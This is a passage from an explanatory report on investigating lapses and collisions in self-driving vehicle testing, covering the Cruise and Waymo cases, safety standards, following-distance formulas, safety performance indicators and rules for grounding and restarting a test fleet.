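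The results of any method also depend on the evidence. Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news coverage, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They thought the road was unlit where Herzberg crossed and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB found street lamps there. They also found few feedback failures, because they did not yet know that Uber's managers had left most of the cabin video unwatched. A company investigating its own lapse can avoid such mistakes because it already has the logs and the video.

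AcciMap also does not show how behaviour drifts from safe to unsafe over time. This matters for supervision because supervisors may look away for a little longer each week without consequence. An investigator would have to compare video from different months to see this drift.

Stanton and colleagues conclude that no single failure causes a collision, which undermines the term "root cause". This conclusion also makes process analysis harder to act on, because with 39 contributing factors, everyone is slightly responsible and nobody knows what to fix first. A company can deal with this by giving each factor an owner and asking which changes would prevent the largest number of similar events.

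No one can draw a full map for every lapse. Stanton and colleagues accept that Britain could not map each of its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year, and would reserve the method for major collisions and recurring types. A test programme could likewise hold a short inquiry into every recorded lapse, and a full one when the lapse could have killed someone or is part of a pattern.

### One small lapse, from the log to a new procedure

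Suppose the delivery van's supervisor takes over to pass some roadworks, then presses the button to switch the ADS back on and lets go of the wheel, but the ADS has not come on. The van drifts towards the centre line for two seconds, covering about 18 metres at 20 mph, before the supervisor notices and steers back. The road is empty, so there is no near miss, and the ADS was off, so there is no autonomy failure.

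If the company treats this as carelessness, a manager reminds the supervisor to check the display, and the company does nothing more. If it holds an inquiry instead, it first asks the supervisor what happened. She says she pressed the button as usual and heard the usual click. The log shows that she did press it, but that the ADS did not start because it couldn't detect the lane markings.

The investigator then applies the substitution test by searching the past month's logs from the whole fleet. In this invented case, supervisors pressed the button 212 times and the ADS refused nine times. After four of those refusals, a different supervisor each time let go of the wheel before noticing, so reminding one of them would not have helped the other three.

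A simple AcciMap connects the causes. The button clicks whether or not the ADS starts, and the only sign that it hasn't started is a small icon that stays grey. The training course teaches supervisors to press the button and release the wheel. The latest software release made the ADS stricter about lane markings, but the change wasn't in the release notes. Safety drivers in the Chinese interviews similarly said that engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed.

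The company changes the procedure the same week. Supervisors must now keep both hands on the wheel until the icon turns green, and say "on" aloud when it does. Engineers add a warning tone for refusals in the next release, and the release notes now include a section on changes to how the ADS starts or stops. The supervisor who let go of the wheel helps write the new instructions. She faces no penalty, because her colleagues did the same thing in the same situation.

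As in the TuSimple crash, the van's crew tried to engage an ADS that wasn't ready. If TuSimple's engineers had investigated a harmless event like the van's, they might have added their automated checks before the truck hit the barrier.

### Who should investigate?

TuSimple investigated itself, but Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), hired outside investigators after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her and then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath.

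Nobody was in the driver's seat, so Cruise had no supervisor to blame. Its leaders concentrated on the other driver. According to Luu's summary of the later inquiry, they were fixated on correcting media reports that their vehicle had caused the accident, and they left out other important information. They were right that the other driver had started the sequence, but Cruise's vehicle was responsible for the dragging.

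The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then commissioned two inquiries, according to a company statement reposted by TipRanks. The engineering firm Exponent would look for the technical root cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel would examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the media.

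According to EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*, the technical inquiry found that the vehicle had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, which contributed to the dragging. The inquiry also found an error in the vehicle's lane mapping.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). The firm found that Cruise had tried to show officials a video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the finding that employees "remained silent" instead of explaining what the officials probably couldn't see. Quinn Emanuel concluded that this was not deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak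 coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise had already removed the managers concerned by then.

Quinn Emanuel's inquiry was serious, and few outsiders could have obtained so many documents, but the client had set its limits. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and its owner, GM. The firm examined the process up to the top of Cruise, and its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length. But the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies.

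Its conclusion about deception also needs qualifying. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors could hold Cruise accountable in ways that a commissioned review could not.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

Public investigators offer more independence. Sumwalt told the Senate that the NTSB sets no rules and certifies nobody, and that its recommendations are meant to prevent further accidents. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions from civil lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information from it. That protection doesn't cover criminal trials, so a supervisor still has reason to be careful about what they tell investigators.

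Sumwalt described another reason why responsibility can go unassigned. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a test vehicle it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. If each level of government leaves the matter to the other, nobody checks before a crash how the computer and the person share control.

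Britain has investigation branches for aviation, shipping and railways, but has long left road collisions mainly to the police, who look for offences. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for new inspectors to identify and reduce the risks that automated vehicles create, and states that establishing blame or liability is not their role. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they won't depend on a company's goodwill or on the questions it chooses to ask. The police can still investigate the same event for a prosecution.

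The inspectors may do little for supervised testing. Their remit covers vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and a prototype that needs a safety driver would not normally be authorised. Test programmes in 2026 could not rely on the inspectors in any case. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British company whose supervisor falls asleep will usually have to investigate the lapse itself, under its own safety case.

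## How unexpected behaviour by other road users enters the safety case

After a collision, a company often says that another road user did something unexpected. This can mean that the behaviour was unlawful, that it was rare, that it was unforeseeable (nobody could reasonably expect a developer to plan for it), or that the collision was unavoidable (no reasonable driving would have prevented it). A safety case depends mainly on whether the behaviour was foreseeable and the collision avoidable, but crash reports and company statements tend to dwell on who broke the rules.

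### Four examples

| What the other person does | Unlawful? | Rare? | Unforeseeable? | Collision unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses between junctions | In some places | No | No | Seldom, if the pedestrian is in view |
| A child runs out from behind a parked car | In some places | On any one street | No | Depends mainly on the vehicle's speed beforehand |
| A driver comes the wrong way along the road | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
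| A driver hits a test vehicle from behind after it brakes for nothing | Usually | No | No | No, because the ADS could have kept going |

Pedestrians in Britain may generally cross wherever they like, while many American states restrict crossing between junctions. The danger is the same under both laws, yet a developer that planned only for lawful behaviour could ignore these crossings in those states but not in Britain. Uber's software had roughly this gap, since it did not account for pedestrians who meant to cross outside a crosswalk.

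A test fleet can regularly meet events that a single driver may never see. Suppose a vehicle meets a wrong-way driver once per million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 45% chance of meeting one. A fleet of 200 test vehicles that each cover 100 miles a day, 300 days a year, will meet about six every year. The company therefore has to plan for events that most of its engineers have never seen while driving.

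All four examples are foreseeable. The 2023 collision in San Francisco, in which a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, comes closer to being unforeseeable, though crash investigators know that people hit by one vehicle are sometimes hit by a second. Almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened, so a fair reviewer needs to see which assumptions the company had written down beforehand.

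### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The imaginary delivery van's sensors and software might all work as designed, for example, but fail to recognise a pedestrian who is carrying a sheet of plywood. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

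| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer changes the design or restricts where the vehicle drives | The developer confirms that the vehicle copes |
| **Unknown** | The developer searches for these through analysis and testing | No action needed |

The pedestrian carrying plywood starts in the bottom left box, with the unknown hazards. Once somebody sees the van fail to recognise such a pedestrian, the scenario moves up to the known hazards, where engineers can work on it. A developer can never show that the bottom left box is empty, so it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

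Road testing can reveal unknown hazards, but until the company finds a hazard, the main protection against it is a supervisor who has not trained for it.

A programme can roughly estimate how much it has yet to discover with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If *N* is the number of surprises in the log and *n*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about:

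*P* = *n*₁ / *N*

With 400 surprises in the log and 60 types seen only once, about 15% of future surprises will be of types not yet in the log. This estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the types, and it covers only recorded surprises. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

### Listing assumptions with IEEE 2846

Another standard, IEEE 2846, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), covers what a developer assumes about how other road users move. For a set of common situations, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume limits, including how hard a car ahead might brake, how fast a neighbouring vehicle might move sideways, and how fast a pedestrian might emerge from behind an obstacle.

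The standard doesn't set the numbers developers assume. One developer could assume that a hidden pedestrian emerges at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, and another could assume 3, the speed of a running child. Both could follow the standard, but their vehicles would need to pass parked cars at very different speeds. If developers write down the speed they assumed, critics can at least challenge it.

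### How one assumption sets the following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A vehicle that keeps these distances and responds properly when it loses them should never cause a collision, but this depends on one assumption, that other road users stay within set limits.

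For one car following another, the formula assumes the worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the response time. The rear car might accelerate at *a* during that time, after which it brakes at *b*. *B* is the hardest braking expected from the front car.

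Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², the gap is:

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the developer assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², only the last term changes:

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 33.3 = 32.0 m

The assumption about the other driver therefore shortens the gap by more than eight metres, with no change to the vehicle's sensors, software or brakes. If the developer has chosen 32 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the rear car hits it at about 18 mph in the worst case. The rear car could still avoid the collision by braking harder than planned. At 5 m/s² it would stop almost three metres short, but harder braking leaves any driver behind it less time to react.

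A developer can't solve this by assuming the worst about every other road user, because the ADS would then have to leave a long gap to the car ahead. Other drivers will move into that gap, and each time they do, the ADS has to slow down to reopen it. A car ahead can also stop faster than any brakes allow if it hits something. In the safety case, the developer has to justify its choice between these dangers, preferably with measurements of how hard people brake on the test roads.

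### The competent and careful driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It states that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The standard is a competent and careful human driver. An annex contains two mathematical models of such a driver, covering cars that cut in, cars that leave the lane to reveal a slower vehicle, and cars ahead that brake.

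In the simpler model, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then decelerates at up to about 7.6 m/s². If this driver can't avoid the collision, regulators can treat the collision as unpreventable.

The regulation's original text, which Lexploria reproduces, also contained a direct rule for cut-ins. The system had to avoid the collision if the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision (TTC) was longer than:

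*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part is the distance needed to lose that speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², *v*²/(2 × 6), divided by *v* to turn it into a time to collision. The rest allows for a response. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A driver who cuts in 13 metres ahead creates a collision the system must prevent. A driver who cuts in 11 metres ahead does not, although the system still has to reduce the harm as well as a competent and careful driver could.

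A sharp limit like this is easy to test, but it applies only once the other car begins to move across. A good driver may have noticed earlier that the neighbouring lane was ending and dropped back. The regulation's two driver models also don't match real drivers closely. In simulations of 38 near-crashes with cars cutting in, one model generally braked later than the people involved had. Using that model as the standard would excuse some collisions that ordinary drivers avoid.

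The regulation also has a broader requirement for "anticipatory behaviour", for example around pedestrians and vehicles cutting in. This requirement is closer to what people mean by careful driving, but it is harder to turn into a pass mark.

### The new UN regulation

A wider regulation will soon cover automated driving beyond lane keeping. National representatives at the UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, with support from all the major car markets, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. It isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text, draft Regulation 185, to the 62 parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It would be blocked if more than a fifth of them, at least 13, objected.

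*Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles by Britain's Department for Transport, quotes the new standard, which requires the automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". The law firm Sidley quotes another requirement from the parallel global rules, that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". Compliance with that requirement depends heavily on what counts as a cause.

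The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management system and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. An annex lists behaviours to consider, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But delegates disagreed over a proposal to define animals as road users, partly because some wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

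Manufacturers will largely decide for themselves what a competent and careful driver would do. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them use a model of a driver, a list of good behaviours, or both, without favouring any approach. They have to explain their choice and take account of national differences.

Britain is leaning towards a safety standard based on driving behaviours. The Department for Transport found no clear definition of careful and competent driving among the responses to an earlier consultation. Respondents mostly described what such a driver does, such as anticipating hazards and taking particular care around vulnerable people. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a company has met one. Under its draft principles, a vehicle should predict hazards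 as well as respond to them, and any comparison with human drivers should use people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, and who drive in similar places.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo built the best-known driver model of this kind, NIEON, named for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced papers on how quickly an attentive person responds when a crash is imminent and how to compare an ADS with that person.

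Older methods often assumed the same reaction time for every driver. Waymo's model starts from what the driver expects. Someone following a car expects it to keep going, and responds once there is enough evidence that it won't. That evidence builds up faster, and the response comes sooner, when the car ahead brakes hard with its brake lights on than when it slows gently in the distance.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, and described it as a benchmark for a careful, competent driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind it. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. Applied to driving, it describes a person who keeps predicting what will happen next and picks the action most likely to lead to an acceptable outcome, while trying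 to reduce uncertainty. Schumann and colleagues argue that earlier models were fragmented, because each covered only certain situations or a single part of the response, such as its timing. A unified model should also predict whether the driver brakes or steers, and how hard.

An attentive driver is a more demanding benchmark than an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. This benchmark also lets a company assess a single event instead of waiting for millions of miles of crash data. But a good score has limited meaning, as became clear in January 2026.

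### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the camera footage. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her.

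Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact at under 6 mph. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The large difference in speed comes from a small difference in when braking starts. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the robotaxi needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, while the human driver, still doing 14 mph at contact, has braked for only about 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers that two-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second. The comparison therefore depends on whether Waymo's estimate of human response time, which its statement doesn't give, is accurate to within a fraction of a second.

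A slower approach would have mattered more. If the same human driver had passed the queue at 10 mph, with the same response time and braking, they would have covered much less ground before responding, and the car could have stopped within about 1.25 metres once it started braking. With a response time of one second, they would have stopped about three metres short of the girl.

Waymo's comparison seems to assume that the human driver would have been travelling at the robotaxi's speed, and to compare only how well each would have reacted. That leaves out whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation that centres on whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby.

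A speed of 17 mph can be lawful and still too fast for the place. The limit at the point of collision was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the robotaxi had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible but doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car braked over the last three metres or so, it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in the roughly nine metres before that, with a gentle acceleration of 0.7 m/s².

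The girl's crossing was foreseeable. It was rare only in the sense that most children don't cross like that on most mornings. Whether the collision was avoidable depends on how far back the analysis begins. It may have been impossible to stop in time once she came into view, but a driver could have slowed down on seeing the queue. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Should developers choose their own benchmark?

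The Santa Monica statement illustrates why people object to a developer defining the human driver with which its vehicle is compared. The developer chooses the response time, the starting speed and the situations to compare, and can publicise the comparisons that favour it. This can happen without bad faith, since an engineer choosing among several reasonable values may find it easiest to defend the one that makes the vehicle look good.

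Peer review helps with some of this. The research behind the Reference Driver, by four researchers at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology, appeared in *Nature Communications*. Reviewers can check whether a model reproduces human behaviour in experiments, but they don't normally check how a company applies it to a collision months later.

Anyone can look up the numbers in Regulation 157's models and repeat the calculation. These models can be too lenient, though, so a model from a public body isn't necessarily better. A developer could make its own model nearly as easy to check by publishing the settings before an incident and letting outsiders run it on the recorded data. For a case like Santa Monica, the developer could also report two results, one starting from the vehicle's actual speed and one from the speed at which careful drivers pass the school.

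### What fault does and does not show

Companies often defend their testing by pointing out that other people cause most incidents, and this is frequently true. In the analysis that Chen and Shladover cite, other parties were responsible for 94% of test-vehicle crashes, and Waymo's 2020 paper attributed all eight of its most severe events at least partly to somebody else's error. In most of Uber's recorded incidents before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car.

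Fault matters for deciding who pays and whether anyone should face prosecution. It is also some evidence about safety, because an ADS that kept running red lights would soon be at fault in many crashes. But a high share of blameless crashes doesn't show that a fleet is safe. Consider these invented figures:

| Crashes per million miles | Ordinary vans | Test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The van's fault | 2 | 0.5 |
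| Somebody else's fault | 2 | 7.5 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |
| Somebody else's share | 50% | 94% |

The test fleet is rarely at fault but has twice as many crashes. Some of the extra crashes could come from driving that is lawful but hard for other road users to predict. Checking this requires the per-mile rate of each kind of crash, both for the fleet and for human drivers on the same roads.

Needless braking is the clearest example. Suppose a driver follows a test vehicle at 20 m/s with a one-second gap, or 20 metres. This is too close, but many people drive that way. The test vehicle brakes to a stop for no reason, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then brakes at 8 m/s². If the test vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the driver stops five metres short. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (27 mph). The police will probably blame the driver behind,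 although a court might divide responsibility. For the safety case, this is an autonomy failure that led to a collision, and engineers can prevent similar collisions by correcting the false alarm or limiting how hard the ADS brakes when a detection is uncertain.

Other collisions give the developer much less to correct. In May 2024 a car rear-ended a Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway while a test driver was in the Waymo's driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*, Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. A careful human driver could probably have done little to avoid the collision, but the authorities couldn't say at the time which vehicle was at fault.

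A wrong-way collision in Los Angeles in September 2026 is harder to judge. The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's report, in which an SUV travelling at high speed crossed a junction and three lanes of traffic towards the robotaxi. The robotaxi had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver seems clearly at fault. But if an oncoming driver doesn't stop, braking only makes the impact less severe, and a vehicle has to move aside to avoid the collision. The report doesn't include the distances that would show whether the robotaxi had the time or space to do so.

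According to the Department for Transport's consultation, Britain's law commissions once considered requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The government instead proposes the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is better for pedestrians because careful drivers allow for other people's mistakes.

### Toyota's collision at the Paralympic village

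On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a self-driving shuttle with an operator on board, hit a visually impaired pedestrian in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. Toyota (2021) apologised and suspended the service. The pedestrian, Japanese judo competitor Aramitsu Kitazono, suffered cuts and bruises that forced him out of his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

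Toyota published its analysis four days after the collision. The shuttle was turning right at a junction without signals when it detected a person and stopped. The operator checked that it was safe, started the vehicle again and then began to slow it manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian approaching the junction and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator also pressed the emergency brake. The shuttle hit Kitazono before it stopped.

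Both the ADS and the supervisor responded too late. Toyota looked at the junction as well as the operator's decision to set off and the pedestrian's walking into the vehicle's path. An inquiry into fault might have stopped at either of those actions. Only two guides were on duty at the junction, too few to watch people and vehicles coming from several directions, and they had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides couldn't keep such a junction safe on their own.

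Reuters' *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palettes after Olympic village accident* (2021) reports that Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's chief executive, said the accident showed how difficult it was for the vehicle to operate among visually impaired people in the village. People who step out without seeing a vehicle are part of normal traffic in a Paralympic village, though they might count as a surprise on an ordinary street. The shuttles had already served the Olympics, and Toyota acknowledged that guides needed different training for the Paralympics even where the operations looked the same. The roads and speeds in the operational design domain hadn't changed, but the road users had, and a safety case that describes only roads, speeds and weather would miss such a change.

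The service resumed on 31 August with more than 20 guides at junctions, up from six, split into separate groups for vehicles and pedestrians. Toyota also added crew members, made the warning sound louder, and gave operators manual control of acceleration, braking and stopping. Manual control makes the most sense together with the other changes, because the operator had already been controlling the shuttle's movements just before the collision and needed more help seeing who was coming.

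### Turning a surprise into a rule

A test programme can do the same after a near miss. Suppose a child runs out between two parked cars, and the delivery van, driving at 20 mph, stops a metre short. The safety case was based on hidden pedestrians emerging at 1.5 m/s, but according to the log, this child was running at 3 m/s.

The van passes parked cars with 1.5 metres to spare. At the assumed speed, a pedestrian would be visible for a full second before reaching the van's path. The running child was visible for half a second. A supervisor who needs one second to respond can't help in that time, so the company can no longer list the supervisor as a protection against this hazard. This time the ADS braked promptly, and the child happened to appear far enough ahead. The company makes four changes:

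| Where it goes | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard log | Children may run from between parked cars at 3 m/s or more. The supervisor can't be relied on to respond. One named engineer is responsible for the entry |
| Test scenarios | A child emerges at 1 to 5 m/s, at different distances ahead, from behind cars and vans of different heights |
| Supervisor instruction | Drive manually past queues or rows of parked cars near a school, at no more than 10 mph |
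| Route limit | Avoid streets next to schools during drop-off and pick-up times |

The test scenarios need to cover a range of cases, because replaying this one incident would show only that the van can stop for this child. Engineers should also vary the van's position. If there is room, driving a metre further from the parked cars keeps the running child in view for about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5.

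The instruction to slow down works even when the supervisor responds no faster. With a one-second response and braking at 8 m/s², the van needs about 14 metres to stop from 20 mph but less than 6 metres from 10 mph. The stretch of road in which a child could appear too late for the van to stop is therefore less than half as long.

A route limit gives the quickest protection, but the ADS gains no experience of the streets it avoids. The company still has to deal with children running out before it can offer deliveries there. It can stage the scenario on a closed track with a moving dummy, at the full range of speeds, and keep the limit until the van passes the test. It also has to look for the same hazard elsewhere on its routes, since children run out near playgrounds, bus stops and ice-cream vans as well as schools.

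## How an incident should change the test programme

After an incident, a company has to check whether the safety case for its testing still holds. The incident may refute a claim, reveal that a claim is missing, or leave the argument intact.

Suppose the delivery van's safety case claims that supervisors always brake within one second of a visible failure. If cabin video from a near miss shows an alert supervisor taking 1.6 seconds, the claim is false, and the company has to revisit everything that relied on it, such as the speeds it allows near pedestrians. The supervisor who let go of the wheel before the ADS had come on exposed a missing claim, because nobody had thought it necessary to argue that supervisors can tell whether the ADS is driving.

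If another driver runs into the van while it waits at a red light, the safety argument probably still holds. Managers may be tempted to reach this conclusion too often because it requires no further work. A reviewer can guard against that by listing the claims the incident tested and explaining why each one still holds.

### Safety performance indicators

A company shouldn't wait for an incident to find out that a claim in its safety case is false. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which it defines broadly as performance metrics related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposes a stricter definition, under which an indicator needs a metric, supporting measurements, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that becomes false when the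 metric crosses the threshold.

Under this definition, smooth cornering is a safety performance indicator only if the safety case depends on it. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses becomes an indicator only once the company decides how many misses the other sensors can make up for. Some indicators, such as missed detections, give early warning, while others, such as collisions, count harm that has already happened.

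A single incident doesn't always breach a threshold. In an example from Koopman and Kane, a company allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. When one occurs, the company has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether it is the one allowed for or part of a trend.

The same reasoning works for a small fleet. Suppose ten delivery vans drive 5,000 miles a week in total, and the safety case allows one near miss per 10,000 miles. If that rate is right, the chance of two or more near misses in a week is about 9%, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. Three in a week should therefore prompt a review, though two could easily be bad luck.

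### Three indicators for a test programme

These thresholds are illustrative. A real company would derive its own from its safety case and set them before an incident, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons for a looser limit.

| Indicator | Claim | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Missed takeovers | Supervisors handle at least 99 of every 100 autonomy failures | More than 3 misses in the last 300 real and planted failures |
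| Inattention | Supervisors watch the road for the whole shift | More than 18 seconds an hour spent in glances away of over two seconds |
| Surprises absent from the hazard log | The log covers nearly everything the vans meet on these routes | More than 10 of the last 200 surprises |

**Missed takeovers.** The threshold is a miss rate of 1 in 100, at which the improved ADS described earlier is as safe to test as the early version. Chance affects this indicator too. Supervisors whose true miss rate is 1 in 200 would breach the threshold about 7% of the time, and those whose true rate is 1 in 50 would breach it about 85% of the time. A count of takeovers alone would never include a miss, so the company also has to count failures that nobody noticed on the road, which it can find by reprocessing recordings.

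**Inattention.** The limit of 18 seconds an hour is 0.5% of the time. If failures come at random moments, supervisors would miss about 1 in 200 because they were looking away. That is half the allowance for missed takeovers, and the other half is for supervisors who are watching but misjudge what they see. The 26.5-second glance on Vasquez's first loop would have exceeded the hourly limit on its own. The company should also calculate the figure for each person, because if one of 50 supervisors looks away for ten minutes an hour and the others never do, the average is only 12 seconds.

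**Surprises absent from the hazard log.** This ratio also falls when supervisors stop reporting surprises, so the company should check it against randomly chosen recordings. Some surprises need a response whatever the ratio is. If the van fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood, the company should act without waiting for ten more new surprises.

### Continue, restrict or stop

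The right response depends on where the failure could happen again and whether a supervisor could catch it.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The claims survive, or the event falls within its allowance | A driver hits the van at a red light |
| Restrict routes, speed or weather | The failure happens only in conditions the company can avoid | The van misses pedestrians in heavy rain |
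| Add a supervisor | A colleague would have time to notice the lapse | Cabin video shows phone use |
| Go back to earlier software | The failure began with an update | The van starts braking late after a new release |
| Ground the fleet | Nobody knows the cause, or supervisors can't respond in time | The van steers suddenly towards oncoming traffic |

Grounding only the van that failed makes sense if its hardware was faulty, but a software fault is present in every van running that release.

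One event can justify a restriction. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It decided on a recall four days later, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed in May. Waymo could act without knowing how often this happened, because the event had already shown that the vehicle might not stop for water it couldn't cross.

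### Stopping and restarting in practice

Developers don't appear to publish numerical thresholds for grounding or restarting a fleet. The 2020 edition of PAS 1881 required a trial's safety case to include abort criteria, but the public usually learns about decisions to ground or restart a fleet only afterwards, from documents such as recall filings.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains one of the clearest examples. In April 2026 Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures such as improving the vehicles' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and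 addressed the root causes. It started installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every affected vehicle by 29 June.

The second condition for restarting was stricter than the first, since a company can introduce a mitigation without understanding why the failure happened. But the filing doesn't give the number of construction zones the new software had to handle correctly, in simulation or on the road, before Waymo trusted it.

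For the delivery vans, a written restart rule might have four steps:

1. Engineers reproduce the failure in simulation or on a track, and show that it disappears with the fix and comes back without it.
2. Someone outside the software team checks the revised safety case.
3. The vans return to a single route with two people on board, much as Uber did in Pittsburgh.
4. The company lifts each restriction after a distance, or a number of relevant encounters, that it set before the restart.

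### How much driving confirms a fix

Suppose a failure occurred once per 50,000 miles before the fix. If the fix did nothing and failures occur at random, the probability of driving *m* miles without one is:

*P* = e^(−*m*/50,000)

If the rate is unchanged, the probability of driving 150,000 miles without a recurrence is e⁻³, or about 0.05. A company that drives that far without one can therefore reject an unchanged rate at the 5 percent level. If it plans instead for a test that allows one recurrence, it needs about 237,000 miles. Ten vans that each drive 100 miles a day would take 150 days to cover 150,000 miles.

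Even a clean run of 150,000 miles doesn't show that the fix worked well. If the fix only halved the failure rate, there would be a 22% chance of no recurrence over that distance. If it cut the rate to a tenth, there would be a 26% chance of at least one recurrence.

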